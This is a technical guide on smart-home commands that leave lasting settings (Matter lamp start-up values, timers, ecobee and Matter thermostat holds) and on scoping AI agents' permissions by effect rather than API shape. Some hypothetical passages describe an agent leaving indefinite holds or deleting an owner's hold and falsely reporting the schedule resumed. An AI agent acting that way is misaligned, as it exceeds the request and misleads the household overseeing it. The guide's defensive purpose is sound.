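# One-time device commands that leave lasting settings behind, and how to set AI agents' permissions for them

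## What a device command is and what can remain after it

A smart-home device is a lamp, thermostat, lock or other appliance that takes instructions over a network. Most instructions change what the device is doing now, and some also change what it will do later without further instruction. People used to send these instructions themselves, from a phone app or a wall panel. Now AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step, send them too. Whoever connects an agent to a home has to decide which instructions it may send without asking first.

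Suppose a lamp's owner has set it to stay dark after a power cut, and the lamp can be sent two requests, "turn on" and "turn on whenever power returns". Each arrives as one short message, and the lamp returns a success code for both. "Turn on" lights the lamp but leaves the owner's setting unchanged, so if the power then fails at midnight and returns at one, the lamp stays dark. "Turn on whenever power returns" replaces that setting. It produces no light when it arrives, but the lamp lights up when the power returns at one, and again after every later power cut until someone changes the setting back.

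"Turn on" and "turn on whenever power returns" are both one-shot commands, which are single requests worded to ask for one action now, such as lighting up or storing a value. A lasting effect is a difference in the device's later behaviour that remains once the requested action is finished. Only "turn on whenever power returns" has one on this lamp. A lamp that stays lit all evening after "turn on" does not count, because light was what was requested and the next press of the switch ends it.

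### Inside the lamp

The lamp in this example follows Matter, a smart-home standard from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body. According to the Matter Handbook, the first version came out in November 2022 and version 1.6 in June 2026. The handbook's *Device Data Model* explains three terms from the standard that often come up in discussions of device permissions. An attribute is a value that other devices can read and sometimes write, such as a lamp's brightness level. A command is an action that other devices can invoke, such as locking a door. A cluster groups the attributes and commands that belong to one function.

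Switching belongs to the On/Off cluster. "Turn on" is its command On, which carries no parameters and changes an attribute called OnOff from false to true. Other devices can read OnOff but cannot write it directly. For "turn on whenever power returns" the cluster has no command at all. The sender writes a value to another attribute, StartUpOnOff. Matter.js, an open-source implementation of the standard, reproduces the possible values as Matter 1.5.1 defines them. Off and On fix the state in which the lamp starts. Toggle reverses whatever state the lamp was in before it lost power. An empty value brings the previous state back. (A restart after a software update is an exception: the lamp then returns to its earlier state whatever StartUpOnOff contains.)

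The lamp saves the values set by both requests. The Alliance's definition of the cluster marks both StartUpOnOff and the plain OnOff state as non-volatile, so they survive a loss of power. If StartUpOnOff is empty, an ordinary "turn on" also decides what happens after the next power cut, because the lamp restores its last state. But the next "turn off" replaces that result, whereas a StartUpOnOff value of On remains however many times the lamp is switched on or off. Checking whether a device saves a value is therefore not enough. The check also needs to cover what the device will do differently, after which event, and what would end the change. Those answers separate, for example, an effect that expires by itself from one that appears only after a power cut.

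Owners do not always know what such a setting does. In the forum thread *Leviton D215S Matter integration configuration help*, someone who had just added a wall switch to a home hub asked what "power on behavior on startup" meant. The reply suggested imagining what happens to the bulb when the breaker in the electric panel goes off and on again. Software can reach the setting easily, though. Google's *OnOffTrait.StartUpOnOffEnum* lists the same Off, On and Toggle for programmers who build on its Home platform.

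### Matter's four privileges

A Matter device keeps a list of who may do what on it, and checks every read, write and command against that list. The standard has four levels of privilege, each including the ones before it. Matter.js gives their definitions, which come down to a sentence each:

- View allows a client to read and observe everything except the access list.
- Operate adds the device's primary function, such as switching a lamp.
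- Manage adds changes to the device's persistent configuration.
- Administer adds reading and changing the access list itself.

According to the Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide*, a client by default needs the View privilege to read and the Operate privilege to write an attribute or invoke a command. A cluster's definition can require a higher privilege for particular items. In the On/Off cluster, for example, the On command needs Operate, while writing the StartUpOnOff attribute needs Manage.

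For the lamp, the standard draws the line between privileges about where a cautious owner would want it, but the phrase "persistent configuration" doesn't guarantee that it does so for every device. The text on privileges in Matter.js gives the example of a fan for which Operate is enough both to pick a speed and to change how many revolutions per minute that speed stands for. Anyone who presses "low" after such a change gets the new speed. For a more industrial fan, the same text explains, the rules for the device type could reserve that change for Manage. The privilege a request needs therefore depends on choices made item by item in the standard.

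### From the agent to the device

An agent rarely contacts a lamp directly. It usually goes through software such as Home Assistant, an open-source program that runs a household's devices from a computer in the home. By default, Home Assistant's voice assistant matches a plain request such as "Turn on the kitchen light" against a fixed list of commands, and passes to a language model only what it cannot interpret. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* gives the example "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" The requests that reach a model therefore often leave open which command to send.

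The model picks a tool, which is a function the agent can call, described to it by a name, parameters and optional hints. The call goes to the program that controls the house, often called the hub. Outside apps such as Claude and ChatGPT can also make such calls to Home Assistant over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to AI programs. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes the set-up. The hub translates the call into the lamp's protocol, in this case Matter, and sends it over Wi-Fi or a low-power radio network. The lamp checks the sender's privilege, acts and returns a status to the model by the same route. For many thermostats and appliances, the agent or the hub instead calls the manufacturer's cloud servers, which pass the instruction to the device.

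Every stop on the route has memory, and a value can stay behind at any of them. "Turn on whenever power returns" shows how many places are available for a single wish:

- The agent can write StartUpOnOff, and the lamp keeps the value.
- It can create a rule in the hub that waits for the lamp to reappear on the network and then sends On.
- A manufacturer's cloud service can hold a similar rule.
- The agent's own software can keep watch. Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, in *AIoT Smart Home via Autonomous LLM Agents*, describe SAGE, a research assistant in which the language model writes code that goes on monitoring the state of devices and carries out an instruction when a condition comes true.

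The person who made the request would notice little difference among the three until something breaks or someone wants to remove the agent. The hub's rule stops working when the hub is unplugged, and the agent stops monitoring when it is shut down. The value stored in the lamp stays in effect even when both are off, and deleting the agent's account doesn't change it. Anyone who checks only the hub's list of automations for leftover settings will miss it.

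A Matter lamp checks the privilege of whatever contacts it over the network, which here is the hub, so the check doesn't distinguish the owner's requests from an agent's. According to the Matter SDK guide, the process that adds a device to a home network automatically gives Administer to the controller named as its administrator. A hub with that privilege can write StartUpOnOff for either the owner or an agent. The difference between Operate and Manage therefore restricts an agent only if the hub or the tool also enforces it before the command reaches the lamp.

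### Permissions by API shape

The usual way to restrict an agent is by API shape. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Its shape is the outward form of those requests, meaning the method's name, whether it reads or writes, and whether it takes a few values in one call or a whole rule as an object.

The difference is plain in jango-blockchained's *Home Assistant Tools*, which documents a community project that gives AI programs access to Home Assistant. The control_light tool takes a lamp's name, an action such as turn_on, and optional details such as brightness or colour. The automation_config tool takes the word create, update or delete and a complete automation, including its triggers. The inputs alone show that automation_config is the tool that sets up future actions.

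The wording of an explicit automation like this makes clear that it will act later. For example, openHAB, another open-source hub, lists "Turn on the porch light every day at sunset" as a request users can make through a connected assistant, and anyone who approves it knows when the light will turn on. "Turn on whenever power returns" is equally clear in English, but the lamp receives it as the number 1 in an attribute, which doesn't by itself show that the lamp will act later.

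Permission systems rely on shape for good reasons. A program can read it from the request before anything happens. It is the same for lamps from different makers, so a hub's developers do not have to study every product that users might connect. It is also easy to explain on a settings page. In Home Assistant, for example, the owner chooses which sets of tools an AI app gets. The "Device control" set covers only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The "Home Assistant" set can perform any action but works only for administrators. A read-only option for the main connection removes every tool not marked as read-only. The owner can make these choices without knowing what a particular lamp keeps in memory.

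When Home Assistant first let language models control devices, in June 2024, its developers built the connection on intents, the named requests that its voice assistant already used. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* says they chose intents because these were the project's smallest API, which could control devices and query information but could not create automations or manage devices. Home Assistant's current developer documentation still rules out administrative tasks through that interface. A small interface prevents many actions, including ones with lasting effects, because it offers no way to express them.

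The problem begins when the interface grows, and there is pressure for it to grow. The "Home Assistant" set includes a tool named Call action, which can perform any action and takes the same form for all of them. SAGE goes further by reading a device's API documentation and composing its own calls, so it can use functions for which no programmer wrote a tool. In one example from Rivkin and colleagues, it turns down the screen brightness on a dryer. Their design has one tool for interacting with devices and separate tools for automations, which they call persistent commands. This division identifies commands that are explicitly persistent, but the lamp's power-on setting would presumably come under device interaction, because it is an ordinary value in the device's API and involves no rule.

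Looking more closely at a command's shape doesn't help either. The On/Off cluster has another writable attribute, OnTime, which sets how long the lamp stays lit after a command to turn on for a limited period. Writes to OnTime and StartUpOnOff look alike because each sets one attribute to a small number. But according to Matter.js, writing OnTime has an effect only while such a timed period is running. A permission rule that forbids automations but allows all single calls would let the StartUpOnOff write through, while a rule that forbids all attribute writes would block both that write and the harmless timer adjustment.

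The same thing happens within a single method. Thermostats commonly follow a schedule, a stored list of times and settings that a device or hub applies by itself. On an ecobee thermostat, the same method sets either a hold that ends at the next step of the schedule or a hold with no end, depending only on a parameter. The display shows the same temperature that evening in both cases.

This raises the question of whether an agent's permissions can depend on a request's lasting effect instead of its form. The agent could then switch lamps and adjust timers freely but would have to stop before changing what a lamp does after a power cut, even when the two requests look the same in transit. Whoever writes the rules would need to know what each command leaves behind on a given device, where along the route the value is stored, and what removes it. The check must also happen at a point on the route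 where the parameters are still visible, because a rule based only on the words "Call action" cannot distinguish a lamp's present state from its start-up setting.

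## How to find out what a command leaves behind

Because a success code doesn't show whether a command has left something behind, anyone who writes rules for an agent has to find out some other way, either from the documentation or by trying the command on a real device. Six questions cover what they need to know:

1. What value changes?
2. Where does that value stay: in the device, in another device, in the hub, in a cloud service or in the agent's own software?
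3. What ends the change?
4. What later input does the change override or alter?
5. Who can see it?
6. What single action restores the earlier behaviour?

A command often changes more values than it names. On a lamp that can stay lit for a limited time, Off sets OnOff to false and the timer attribute OnTime to zero, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Application Cluster Specification* (2023). A leftover value might affect how the device responds to later input from a wall switch, a motion sensor, a schedule or the return of power. That input is easy to forget because nothing about it is visible when the command arrives. The end condition for a leftover value can be a time, an event or a command. A factory reset is a poor end condition because it erases every other setting too.

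Anyone in the room can see that a lamp is off, but a changed StartUpOnOff value appears only in an app or program that reads the attribute. Matter devices keep log entries called events so that observers don't miss a change, but the Connectivity Standards Alliance's definition of the On/Off cluster contains no events. Someone who reads StartUpOnOff later can see its current value, but the cluster has no record of when it changed or who changed it.

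Sending the opposite command doesn't always restore the earlier state. Some lamps have a value set in OnLevel, an attribute that fixes the brightness at switch-on. If such a lamp is dimmed to 30% and then receives Off and On, it comes back at the OnLevel brightness, and restoring the 30% requires a new brightness command. Matter.js also describes devices that, because of regulations, accept Off over the network but not On. If an agent switches one off, someone has to start it again by other means.

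### The five classes

A command can have several effects, and each effect gets its own class. The class is the first line in this list that fits:

- Delegating: the command stores a link or a right that lets another device or party act later without the agent.
- State-only: the next ordinary command or schedule step replaces the change.
- Dormant: the stored value changes nothing until a later event, such as a power cut.
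- Self-ending: the change is already in force, and it ends without anyone acting.
- Open-ended: the change is already in force and stays until someone cancels it.

The class of a change depends mostly on what ends it and what later input it alters. Where a value is stored, who can see it and how to restore the old behaviour rarely affect the class, but they belong in the record because whoever cleans up later will need them. A dormant value, like an open-ended effect, usually stays until someone changes it, but it gets a separate class because people can go months without noticing it.

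When a command falls into two classes, the record should have a separate line for each effect, giving its end condition and restoring action. For example, the Matter command OffWithEffect fades a lamp to dark. The darkness is state-only, because the next On ends it. But the lamp may also save its current settings as a "global scene", which another command can bring back later. The saved scene is a dormant effect, and On doesn't delete it. It also replaces the previous global scene, which nobody can recover unless they wrote down its contents beforehand.

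A single effect can also seem to fit two classes. For example, a door code that lets a guest in until Sunday gives someone else a right and also ends by itself. It needs only one line, with "delegating" as the class and Sunday as the end condition.

### Why storage alone is a bad test

Checking only whether a device saves the value would be quicker than working through the questions. For Matter, a program could do this automatically, because the standard's cluster definitions exist as machine-readable files. *Data model XML files*, the guide that accompanies them, lists a set for each version from 1.0 to 1.6.1. A hub's developer could take every attribute that these files mark as non-volatile, treat it as configuration and forbid an agent to change it.

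But that rule would catch every light switch, because the plain OnOff attribute carries the same mark as StartUpOnOff.

The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.0 Core Specification* (2022) requires configuration data to survive a restart unless a cluster's definition makes an exception. It also requires the state of something the device controls, such as a light or a window shade, to survive a restart so that the device can return to it. A value labelled "configuration" therefore probably persists, but values without that label may persist too. The specification also allows one saved attribute to determine how the device restores another, as StartUpOnOff does for OnOff.

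The rule also misses some lasting effects. The On/Off file doesn't mark OnTime or OffWaitTime as non-volatile, but both affect what the lamp does after the command has finished. OffWaitTime, for example, can keep a motion sensor from turning the lamp back on.

Limiting the rule to attributes that are both non-volatile and writable would separate StartUpOnOff, which clients can write, from OnOff, which they can only read. The rule would still miss the timers and any data that clients change through commands. According to the core specification, many clusters keep persistent data that no attribute shows, such as the table of groups a device belongs to. The StoreScene command, for example, saves the device's current settings under a group number and scene number supplied by the sender, replacing any settings already there. A rule that looks for writes to saved attributes would miss this command.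 The non-volatile mark is still useful, but only for finding out whether a value will survive a power cut.

### The same command in different classes

A class applies to a particular call, meaning a command with its arguments sent to a device in a certain state, so the same command, even Off, can fall into different classes on different calls.

Suppose a motion sensor turns on a lamp for ten minutes with the command OnWithTimedOff. The command also sets a 60-second guard period, which starts if someone turns the lamp off early, so that the sensor doesn't turn the lamp back on when it detects them leaving.

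If the ten minutes run out, the lamp turns off and no guard starts. If an Off command arrives after four minutes, the lamp turns off and the 60-second guard starts. If the sensor sends another timed request 20 seconds later, the lamp stays off. After the guard ends, the sensor can turn the lamp on again. An ordinary On command still works during the guard and cancels it.

If someone lit the lamp with a plain On, Off only makes it dark, which is a state-only effect. If the lamp's timer is running, Off also has a self-ending effect, the guard. The message is the same in both cases, so a permission check would have to read the lamp's timers to tell them apart.

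Arguments matter as well. The lamp counts time in tenths of a second. While the ten minutes are running, a client that writes 600 to OnTime makes the lamp go dark one minute later. If the client writes 65,535 instead, the countdown stops, because the Connectivity Standards Alliance's rules exempt that one value from counting down. New timed requests from the sensor don't start it again, since the lamp keeps whichever time is longer, the old or the new. The light stays on until someone turns it off. Writing 600 therefore has a self-ending effect and writing 65,535 an open-ended one, although neither value has to survive a power cut. (OnWithTimedOff can't produce this result by itself. The highest value it accepts is 65,534, or about an hour and 49 minutes.)

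An update to the firmware, the software inside the device, can also change the class. StartUpOnOff and both timers are required only on devices with the optional Lighting feature. If an update adds that feature to a smart plug, Off can start a guard period that it couldn't before. The standard also changes. Revision 6 of the On/Off cluster introduced the Off-only devices mentioned earlier, while the 2023 specification describes revision 5.

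Matter's certification tests deal with this by reading the specification version from the device and then loading the matching set of files. A rule writer can do the same and note the version next to each class. The rule writer should also note two other attributes, ClusterRevision and FeatureMap, which lists the optional features. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance, these two together identify the exact text that a cluster on a device has to follow. They don't cover functions the maker has added, so the record also needs the maker's firmware number, and someone should repeat the test when that number changes.

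### A bench test for undocumented devices

Many devices don't follow a public standard, or follow one only in part. For these, the rule writer can run a test on a spare device:

1. Note the firmware version and put the device in a known state.
2. Take a snapshot by reading every value that the device, the hub and the maker's app will show.
3. Send the call with the exact arguments the agent would use, wait for any fade to finish, and take another snapshot.
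4. Let time pass and watch what the device does.
5. Return the device to its starting state, send the call again, and cross a schedule step. Do the same for a power cut, a competing command and a disconnected controller, with a fresh start each time.
6. Repeat each of these runs without sending the call.

The fresh starts are necessary because one disturbance can remove the effect that the next would have revealed. The runs without the call show what the device would have done anyway. A lamp may be dark after a power cut because of the command or because its owner set it up that way.

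On a Matter device, each cluster has an AttributeList attribute that lists everything to read, including attributes that the hub's screens leave out. The tester needs the Administer privilege to read the access list. Each cluster also has a data version, a counter that goes up whenever one of its attributes changes. If the counter is the same before and after the command being tested, the tester doesn't need to compare that cluster's attributes one by one. Saved scenes may need a separate query using the ViewScene command, which returns their contents.

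Snapshots can also show changes that don't last. A lamp's brightness value drops during a fade and may return to its old level afterwards, so a snapshot taken too early can make a temporary change look lasting. Devices with the "dead front" feature may return errors or placeholder values from their other clusters while they are off. After an Off command, the tester should turn such a device on again and take another snapshot before concluding that its settings have changed.

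A tester can identify effects that end by themselves by waiting long enough. Two hours is long enough for any period that OnWithTimedOff can request. An undocumented device may have no such limit, so an effect that remains after two hours may still end by itself.

Running the test past a schedule step is most useful for thermostats, because it shows whether a hold ends at that step. If the held temperature stays, the tester knows only that the hold lasts past one step. It could still end at the next step or in a week, or it could be permanent. The On/Off cluster has no schedule, so for a lamp this run tests whether the hub's schedule still works.

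Cutting the power reveals a device's start-up settings and which values it had kept only in temporary memory. The tester should pull the plug or switch off the breaker, because a Matter lamp's StartUpOnOff setting doesn't apply to restarts after a software update. It's best to cut the power twice, once with the lamp on and once with it off, because a lamp that always starts on and a lamp that returns to its previous state look the same if both were on when the power failed.

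The competing command should come from whatever normally controls the device. In the motion sensor example, the guard blocks only timed requests like the sensor's, so a tester who sends a plain On during the guard period will see the lamp light up and may conclude that Off left nothing behind.

To help find out where an effect is stored, the tester shuts down the agent, then the hub, then the internet connection, and watches when the effect stops. If it stops when the hub shuts down, the hub was producing it. For a dormant effect, the tester has to combine two disturbances. For example, a lamp may light up after a power cut because of its own setting or because the hub sends On when the lamp reappears. Cutting the lamp's power while the hub is off shows which one is responsible. Links between devices are easy to miss because a wall switch stores its link to a lamp in its own memory, so a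 snapshot of the lamp doesn't contain it. Pressing the nearby switches while the hub is off shows whether such a link exists. Finally, the tester should reconnect everything and keep watching, because a cloud service can send a stored instruction once the connection is back.

These tests will miss some values. Matter allows clusters to keep persistent state that no attribute shows, and makers can add their own attributes and commands. Certification can't test what those additions do, only that they cause no harm and follow the rules for things like discovery and errors. A maker's cloud may also hold settings that neither the device nor the app displays. The tester finds a hidden value only if one of the five disturbances triggers it, so a setting that takes effect only at the first frost would go undetected. The accurate entry for a device that shows nothing is "no lasting effect found",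 followed by the list of disturbances, rather than "state-only".

### The test on Off and on StartUpOnOff

The table shows the test applied to two calls to a Matter lamp with the Lighting feature. Someone turned the lamp on with a plain On command, no timer is running, and StartUpOnOff is set to Off, so the lamp should stay off after a power cut. The hub turns the lamp on every day at sunset. The results are what the specification requires, and a real lamp could behave differently.

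| Step | Off | Writing On to StartUpOnOff |
|---|---|---|
| Second snapshot | OnOff has gone from true to false | StartUpOnOff has gone from Off to On; the lamp is still lit |
| Two hours pass | The lamp stays dark | The lamp stays lit; the new value remains |
| Sunset | The lamp lights up | The lamp stays lit; the new value remains |
| Power cut | The lamp is dark when power returns, as it would have been without the call | The lamp is lit when power returns; without the call it would have been dark |
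| Competing command | On lights the lamp | Off darkens the lamp; the new value remains |
| Hub disconnected | The lamp stays dark | The new value remains, and a power cut still ends with the lamp lit |
| Restoring action | Send On | Write Off to StartUpOnOff |
| Class | State-only | Dormant |

The snapshot shows that the StartUpOnOff write changed a value, but cutting the power is the only way to see what the change does. On an undocumented device, the value might have no readable name or might not appear in the snapshot at all. In either case, the power cut would be the only evidence.

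The starting state affects how to read that evidence. If StartUpOnOff is empty instead of set to Off, the lamp returns to its last state after a power cut, so an ordinary Off command also changes the result of the power-cut run. A tester who treats every such difference as a dormant effect would misclassify the Off command. To check, the tester can send the opposite ordinary command after the call being tested and then cut the power. If On follows Off, the lamp comes back on, so the effect of Off was state-only. If Off follows the StartUpOnOff write, the lamp still comes on when the power returns.

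## Thermostat setpoints and holds

A thermostat heats or cools a room towards a target temperature, the setpoint, which its schedule may change several times a day. When someone asks an agent for 21°C, the thermostat can either return to its schedule at the next scheduled change or stay at 21°C and ignore the schedule. People rarely say which they want, so the agent, the hub or the designer of the thermostat's interface decides.

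### ecobee's setHold function

On an ecobee thermostat, another program changes the temperature by creating a hold with the function setHold. The documentation page ecobee's *Set Hold* lists four hold types, which differ in when the hold ends:

- nextTransition: at the next change in the schedule.
- holdHours: after the number of hours given in the call.
- dateTime: at the date and time given in the call, which can also give a later start.
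- indefinite: only when someone cancels it.

The holdType parameter is optional and defaults to indefinite. A call that omits it therefore sets an indefinite hold, the longest type, but a permission rule that searches calls for the word "indefinite" would miss that call.

The ecobee tutorial *Creating a temperature hold* shows a complete call. At 10:03 on a day in February 2015, a program sends setHold with the type nextTransition and a value of 700, meaning 70.0°F, for both heating and cooling. The reply contains only a status code of 0 and an empty message. To see the hold it has created, the program has to send a second request for the thermostat's events, ecobee's records of departures from the schedule. The new event is set to end at 23:30 that day.

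If the program sends the same call with "indefinite" in place of "nextTransition", the success reply looks the same because it has no field for an end time. The house is also at 70°F all day either way. At 23:30 the nextTransition hold ends and the schedule resumes, perhaps letting the house cool to 62°F for the night. The indefinite hold keeps it at 70°F that night and every night afterwards until someone cancels it.

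Sometimes a hold makes no noticeable difference at first. According to ecobee, setHold creates an event even if the schedule already has the thermostat in the requested state. If the schedule is at 70°F and someone tells an agent to "make sure it's 70 in here", an agent that sends setHold without a type leaves an indefinite hold behind. Nobody can feel the effect until 23:30, when the hold keeps the house at 70°F instead of letting it cool as scheduled. The agent could have avoided this by reading the current setpoint first and sending nothing if it was already 70°F.

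The settings a thermostat applies can differ from those in the call. If the call names one of the thermostat's stored comfort settings, such as "sleep", that setting's temperatures and fan mode replace any others in the call. The server may also adjust requested temperatures that fall outside the permitted range.

The end time can also change during demand response, when a utility adjusts customers' thermostats for a few hours to reduce the load on the grid. Any hold that someone sets during such an event ends when the event ends. If the event runs from 16:00 to 19:00, an indefinite hold set at 17:00 ends at 19:00. A one-hour hold set at 17:00 also ends at 19:00, an hour later than requested. An agent that needs to know when its hold will end should therefore read the stored event after each call.

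### Cancelling an ecobee hold

The resumeProgram function cancels a hold. According to ecobee's *Resume Program*, events form a stack, and the function removes only the top one by default. If an older event is underneath, the thermostat moves to that event instead of its schedule. An agent that receives a success code could therefore be wrong to report that the schedule is running again.

Setting the parameter resumeAll to true clears the whole stack except vacation events, which need a separate function, DeleteVacation, and mandatory demand-response events, which have to run until they end. Home Assistant gives users the same choice with the same default. Its *Resume program* notes that cancelling only the latest event is "rarely needed".

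Clearing every event also risks removing ones that other people set. Suppose the owner of a holiday cottage has set an indefinite hold at 50°F to protect the pipes from freezing at low cost. An agent that sets a two-hour hold for a visiting plumber and then cancels it with resumeAll also removes the owner's hold, so the cottage returns to its normal schedule and heats empty rooms. A command that sounds like a return to normal can therefore have a lasting effect, and undoing it requires knowing the temperature of the deleted hold.

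### Interfaces that make the caller choose

An interface can make the lasting effect harder to overlook by having no default hold type, as in version 2 of ecobee's interface. ecobee's *Create Heat Hold* marks both the temperature and the hold type as required, and explains the values indefinite and nextTransition. A program that omits the type should therefore get an error instead of a permanent hold. The cancel function is also simpler. According to ecobee, it removes any manual holds and resumes the regular schedule, with no setting for how much of a stack to clear.

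IFTTT, a service that links apps and devices, offers indefinite and timed holds as separate actions with different names. IFTTT's *Set thermostat indefinite hold* describes an action that takes a thermostat and a temperature. The action in *Press Button to Set ecobee Temperature Hold* also requires a number of hours. Because the names differ, a permission system based on the names of requests would work for this device. An owner can allow an agent to use the timed action and withhold the indefinite one without software that inspects arguments.

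A thermostat's hold setting may not apply to changes made through a hub. In the SmartThings forum thread *Ecobee integration*, one user suggests setting the ecobee app to hold only until the next schedule event. Another replies that this setting affects only changes made on the thermostat or in ecobee's app, and that changes from SmartThings still become permanent holds. If that is right, an agent working through the hub can create permanent holds even when the owner has chosen temporary ones in the app.

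Even people who write their own rules can overlook the parameter. In a 2015 openHAB forum thread, *Ecobee set program hold*, a user had received an example call with "nextTransition" as the seventh of eight arguments. He then reported that his holds lasted indefinitely and asked whether they could end at the next transition. The helper pointed him back to the seventh argument, and adding it solved the problem.

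### Holds in Matter

Matter represents a thermostat hold with three attributes, all optional for the manufacturer. TemperatureSetpointHold is either On or Off. TemperatureSetpointHoldDuration is a number of minutes, or null for no duration. SetpointHoldExpiryTimestamp is read-only for clients and shows when the hold will end. Revision 7 of the Connectivity Standards Alliance's thermostat cluster definition limits the duration to 1,440 minutes, or 24 hours. A Friday request to "keep it at 16°C until Monday" therefore can't be met with one timed hold, so the agent has to renew the hold each day or leave one in place with no duration.

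Matter.js reproduces the rule for the end time from Matter 1.5.1. When the hold is on and the duration isn't null, the thermostat calculates:

expiry timestamp = current UTC time in seconds + duration in minutes × 60

Suppose the setpoint is 22°C and an agent wants to keep it there for two hours. At 18:00 UTC it writes 120 to the duration and then On to the hold. The thermostat adds 120 × 60 = 7,200 seconds to the current time and sets the expiry timestamp to 20:00. If the schedule was due to lower the temperature to 18°C at 19:00, the room stays at 22°C for an extra hour and then cools.

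If the duration is null instead, the expiry timestamp is null too. The room is just as warm at 19:30, but the hold doesn't end at 20:00. According to the definition, the thermostat should keep such a hold until the system mode changes, for example from heating to cooling. In a house that needs only heating, the hold could last for months unless someone turns it off.

The agent can also change the duration while a hold is running. If it writes 120 again at 19:00, the thermostat counts the 120 minutes from the current time, so the hold ends at 21:00, not 22:00. If it writes null at 19:00, the expiry timestamp becomes null and the two-hour hold no longer has an end time.

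Writing the duration before turning the hold on avoids a hold of unintended length if the agent loses its connection between the two writes. If the agent writes On to TemperatureSetpointHold first and then loses its connection, the thermostat uses whatever duration it already has. That could be null, which makes the hold endless, or it could be 120 from a hold last week, since the duration is non-volatile and its definition contains no rule that clears it when a hold ends.

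Someone looking for leftover holds has to read both the hold attribute and the timestamp, because a null timestamp can mean either a hold with no known end or no hold at all.

Adjusting the temperature by hand doesn't necessarily end a Matter hold either. The definition describes the hold and the setpoint as separate attributes and doesn't list a new setpoint among the things that turn the hold off. If someone turns the thermostat down from 22°C to 19°C, it should then hold 19°C, with the schedule still suspended. The person would feel the room cool and could reasonably think they had undone the agent's change.

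### Setpoints without a hold

An agent can also change the temperature on a Matter thermostat without creating a hold, by writing a new value to OccupiedHeatingSetpoint. How long that value lasts depends on the schedule.

Two flats have the same model of thermostat, with the hold turned off in both. At 19:00 an agent sets each thermostat to 22°C. In one flat, an active schedule has a step to 17°C at 23:00. With the hold off, the thermostat should follow its schedule, so the 22°C setting lasts four hours. In the other flat, no schedule is active (ActiveScheduleHandle is null). Nothing on that thermostat will write another setpoint, so it stays at 22°C until someone changes it. The setting also survives a power cut, because setpoints are non-volatile.

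On thermostats that have the ActiveScheduleHandle attribute, the agent can check it before writing a setpoint. But a null value rules out only a schedule inside the thermostat. If the hub has its own schedule and sends a new setpoint at 23:00, the flat still cools down. A hub's schedule could also change the setpoint during a Matter hold, because a hold suspends the thermostat's internal programme, and its definition has no rule that blocks setpoint writes from outside.

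Other makers follow different rules. *Why Isn't My Schedule Working?*, a help page that thermostat maker Mysa updated in August 2026, lists commands from Apple HomeKit, Google Home and Amazon Alexa separately from holds among the things that can override a schedule. Only the bench test can show how long an ordinary command to such a thermostat lasts.

A setpoint write can also change a value that the agent didn't mention. A thermostat that switches automatically between heating and cooling keeps a minimum gap between the two setpoints. Suppose heating is at 20°C, cooling is at 24°C and the minimum gap is 2.5°C. If an agent raises heating to 23°C, the rule in Matter.js moves cooling to 25.5°C. When the agent later lowers heating to 20°C, the gap is already wide enough, so the rule doesn't apply and cooling stays at 25.5°C. Nobody will notice in January, but on the first hot day the air conditioning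 will start at 25.5°C instead of 24°C, unless a schedule step has set the cooling temperature in the meantime.

Thermostats that detect whether anyone is in the room can delay an effect in a similar way. They have separate setpoints for occupied and unoccupied rooms, so if an agent changes the occupied setpoint while everyone is out, the change has no effect until someone comes home.

A thermostat can keep a better record of changes than a lamp can. Three optional attributes show the source, size and time of the last setpoint change. If the setpoint is 22°C and the last change was +3°C, the previous setpoint was 19°C. The source is less informative because its possible values are manual, schedule and external, and "external" covers writes from both an agent and the owner's phone.

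### Classes of the calls

The table applies the five classes to these calls. Unless otherwise noted, the requested temperature differs from the scheduled one and the hold starts immediately.

| Call | What ends the effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| ecobee setHold, nextTransition | The next schedule step | State-only |
| ecobee setHold, holdHours or dateTime | The time given in the call | Self-ending |
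| ecobee setHold, dateTime with a start on Friday | The end time given in the call | Dormant |
| ecobee setHold, indefinite or no type | Someone cancels it | Open-ended |
| The same call at the temperature already scheduled | Someone cancels it | Dormant |
| The same call during a demand-response event | The end of that event | Self-ending |
| ecobee resumeProgram, removing the owner's indefinite hold | Someone sets the hold again | Open-ended |
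| Matter setpoint write, hold off, schedule active | The next schedule step or setpoint command | State-only |
| Matter setpoint write, hold off, no schedule | The next setpoint command | State-only |
| Matter hold On, duration 120 | 120 minutes pass | Self-ending |
| Matter hold On, duration null | Someone turns it off or changes the mode | Open-ended |
| Writing null to the duration of a running Matter hold | Someone turns it off or changes the mode | Open-ended |

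The nextTransition hold is state-only even though ecobee stores it with an end time, because state-only comes before self-ending in the list of classes.

Changing the setpoint on a thermostat with no active schedule is a state-only command, like switching on a lamp. But a forgotten setpoint can heat an empty flat for weeks, which costs far more than leaving a lamp on. Someone who lets an agent run all state-only commands without asking may want it to ask before changing the setpoint on these thermostats.

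(There is one case in which a Matter hold with no duration might end by itself. When a room is much colder than its setpoint, some thermostats switch their own system mode to emergency heat. Read literally, that is a mode change and would end the hold, but a household can't plan around it.)

### How often people leave holds in place

The most quoted figures on forgotten holds are old. Berkeley Lab's *Measuring the Usability of Programmable Thermostats* reports a survey in which half the homes had their thermostats on long-term hold and 20% had the thermostat's clock set to the wrong time. In an online survey described in *How People Actually Use Thermostats*, 89% of respondents rarely or never used the programming. For *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats* (2015), researchers paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to upload photographs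 of their thermostats. About 40% of owners of programmable thermostats didn't use the programming, and 33% had overridden it.

These surveys show that many people left their thermostats on hold, but they are too old to estimate how many do so now. Many of the thermostats had small screens and buttons that people found hard to use. A photograph also can't show whether a hold had been in place for a day or a year.

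Data from connected thermostats can show how long holds last. *Exploring smart thermostat users' schedule override behaviors and the energy consequences* (Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner, 2020) used a large set of such data. In the ASHRAE Journal interview *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021), Huchuk said that only a small subset of users kept their thermostats on hold continuously and never changed the setpoint. He said that most thermostats had few overrides, and that they affected heating and cooling run times less than people might expect. He suggested that limiting the effects of holds may work better than trying to prevent them.

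But those results may depend on the default hold length. As a next step, Huchuk proposed a comparison with another manufacturer whose thermostats have different defaults. If an agent calls setHold on an ecobee without specifying holdType, the hold lasts indefinitely, whatever length people usually choose at the thermostat. The people in the study had also mostly set their own holds, whereas a household may not know that an agent has set one.

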